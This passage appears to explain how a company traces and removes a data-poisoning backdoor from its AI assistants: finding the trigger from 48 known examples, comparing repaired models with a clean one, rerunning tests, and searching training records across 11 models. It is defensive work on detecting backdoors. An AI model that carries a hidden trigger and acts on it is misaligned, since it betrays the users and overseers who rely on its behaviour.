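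The company can probably identify the trigger from the 48 known examples. It should try the trigger many times on the old and repaired models, and compare the results with those of a model that was never trained on the data. It should also run its ordinary tests again, since removing 1,600 examples may have weakened the assistant on some subjects.

Without records, the company could still search its old training files for the supplier's examples, if it kept both. This would find exact copies but might miss reworded or translated examples, and it wouldn't reveal that one model was built on another. If the files are gone, the company can test all 11 models with the suspected trigger, but a model that doesn't respond to it could still have a backdoor. The company would then have to decide whether to retrain models that may be clean or risk keeping a poisoned one.
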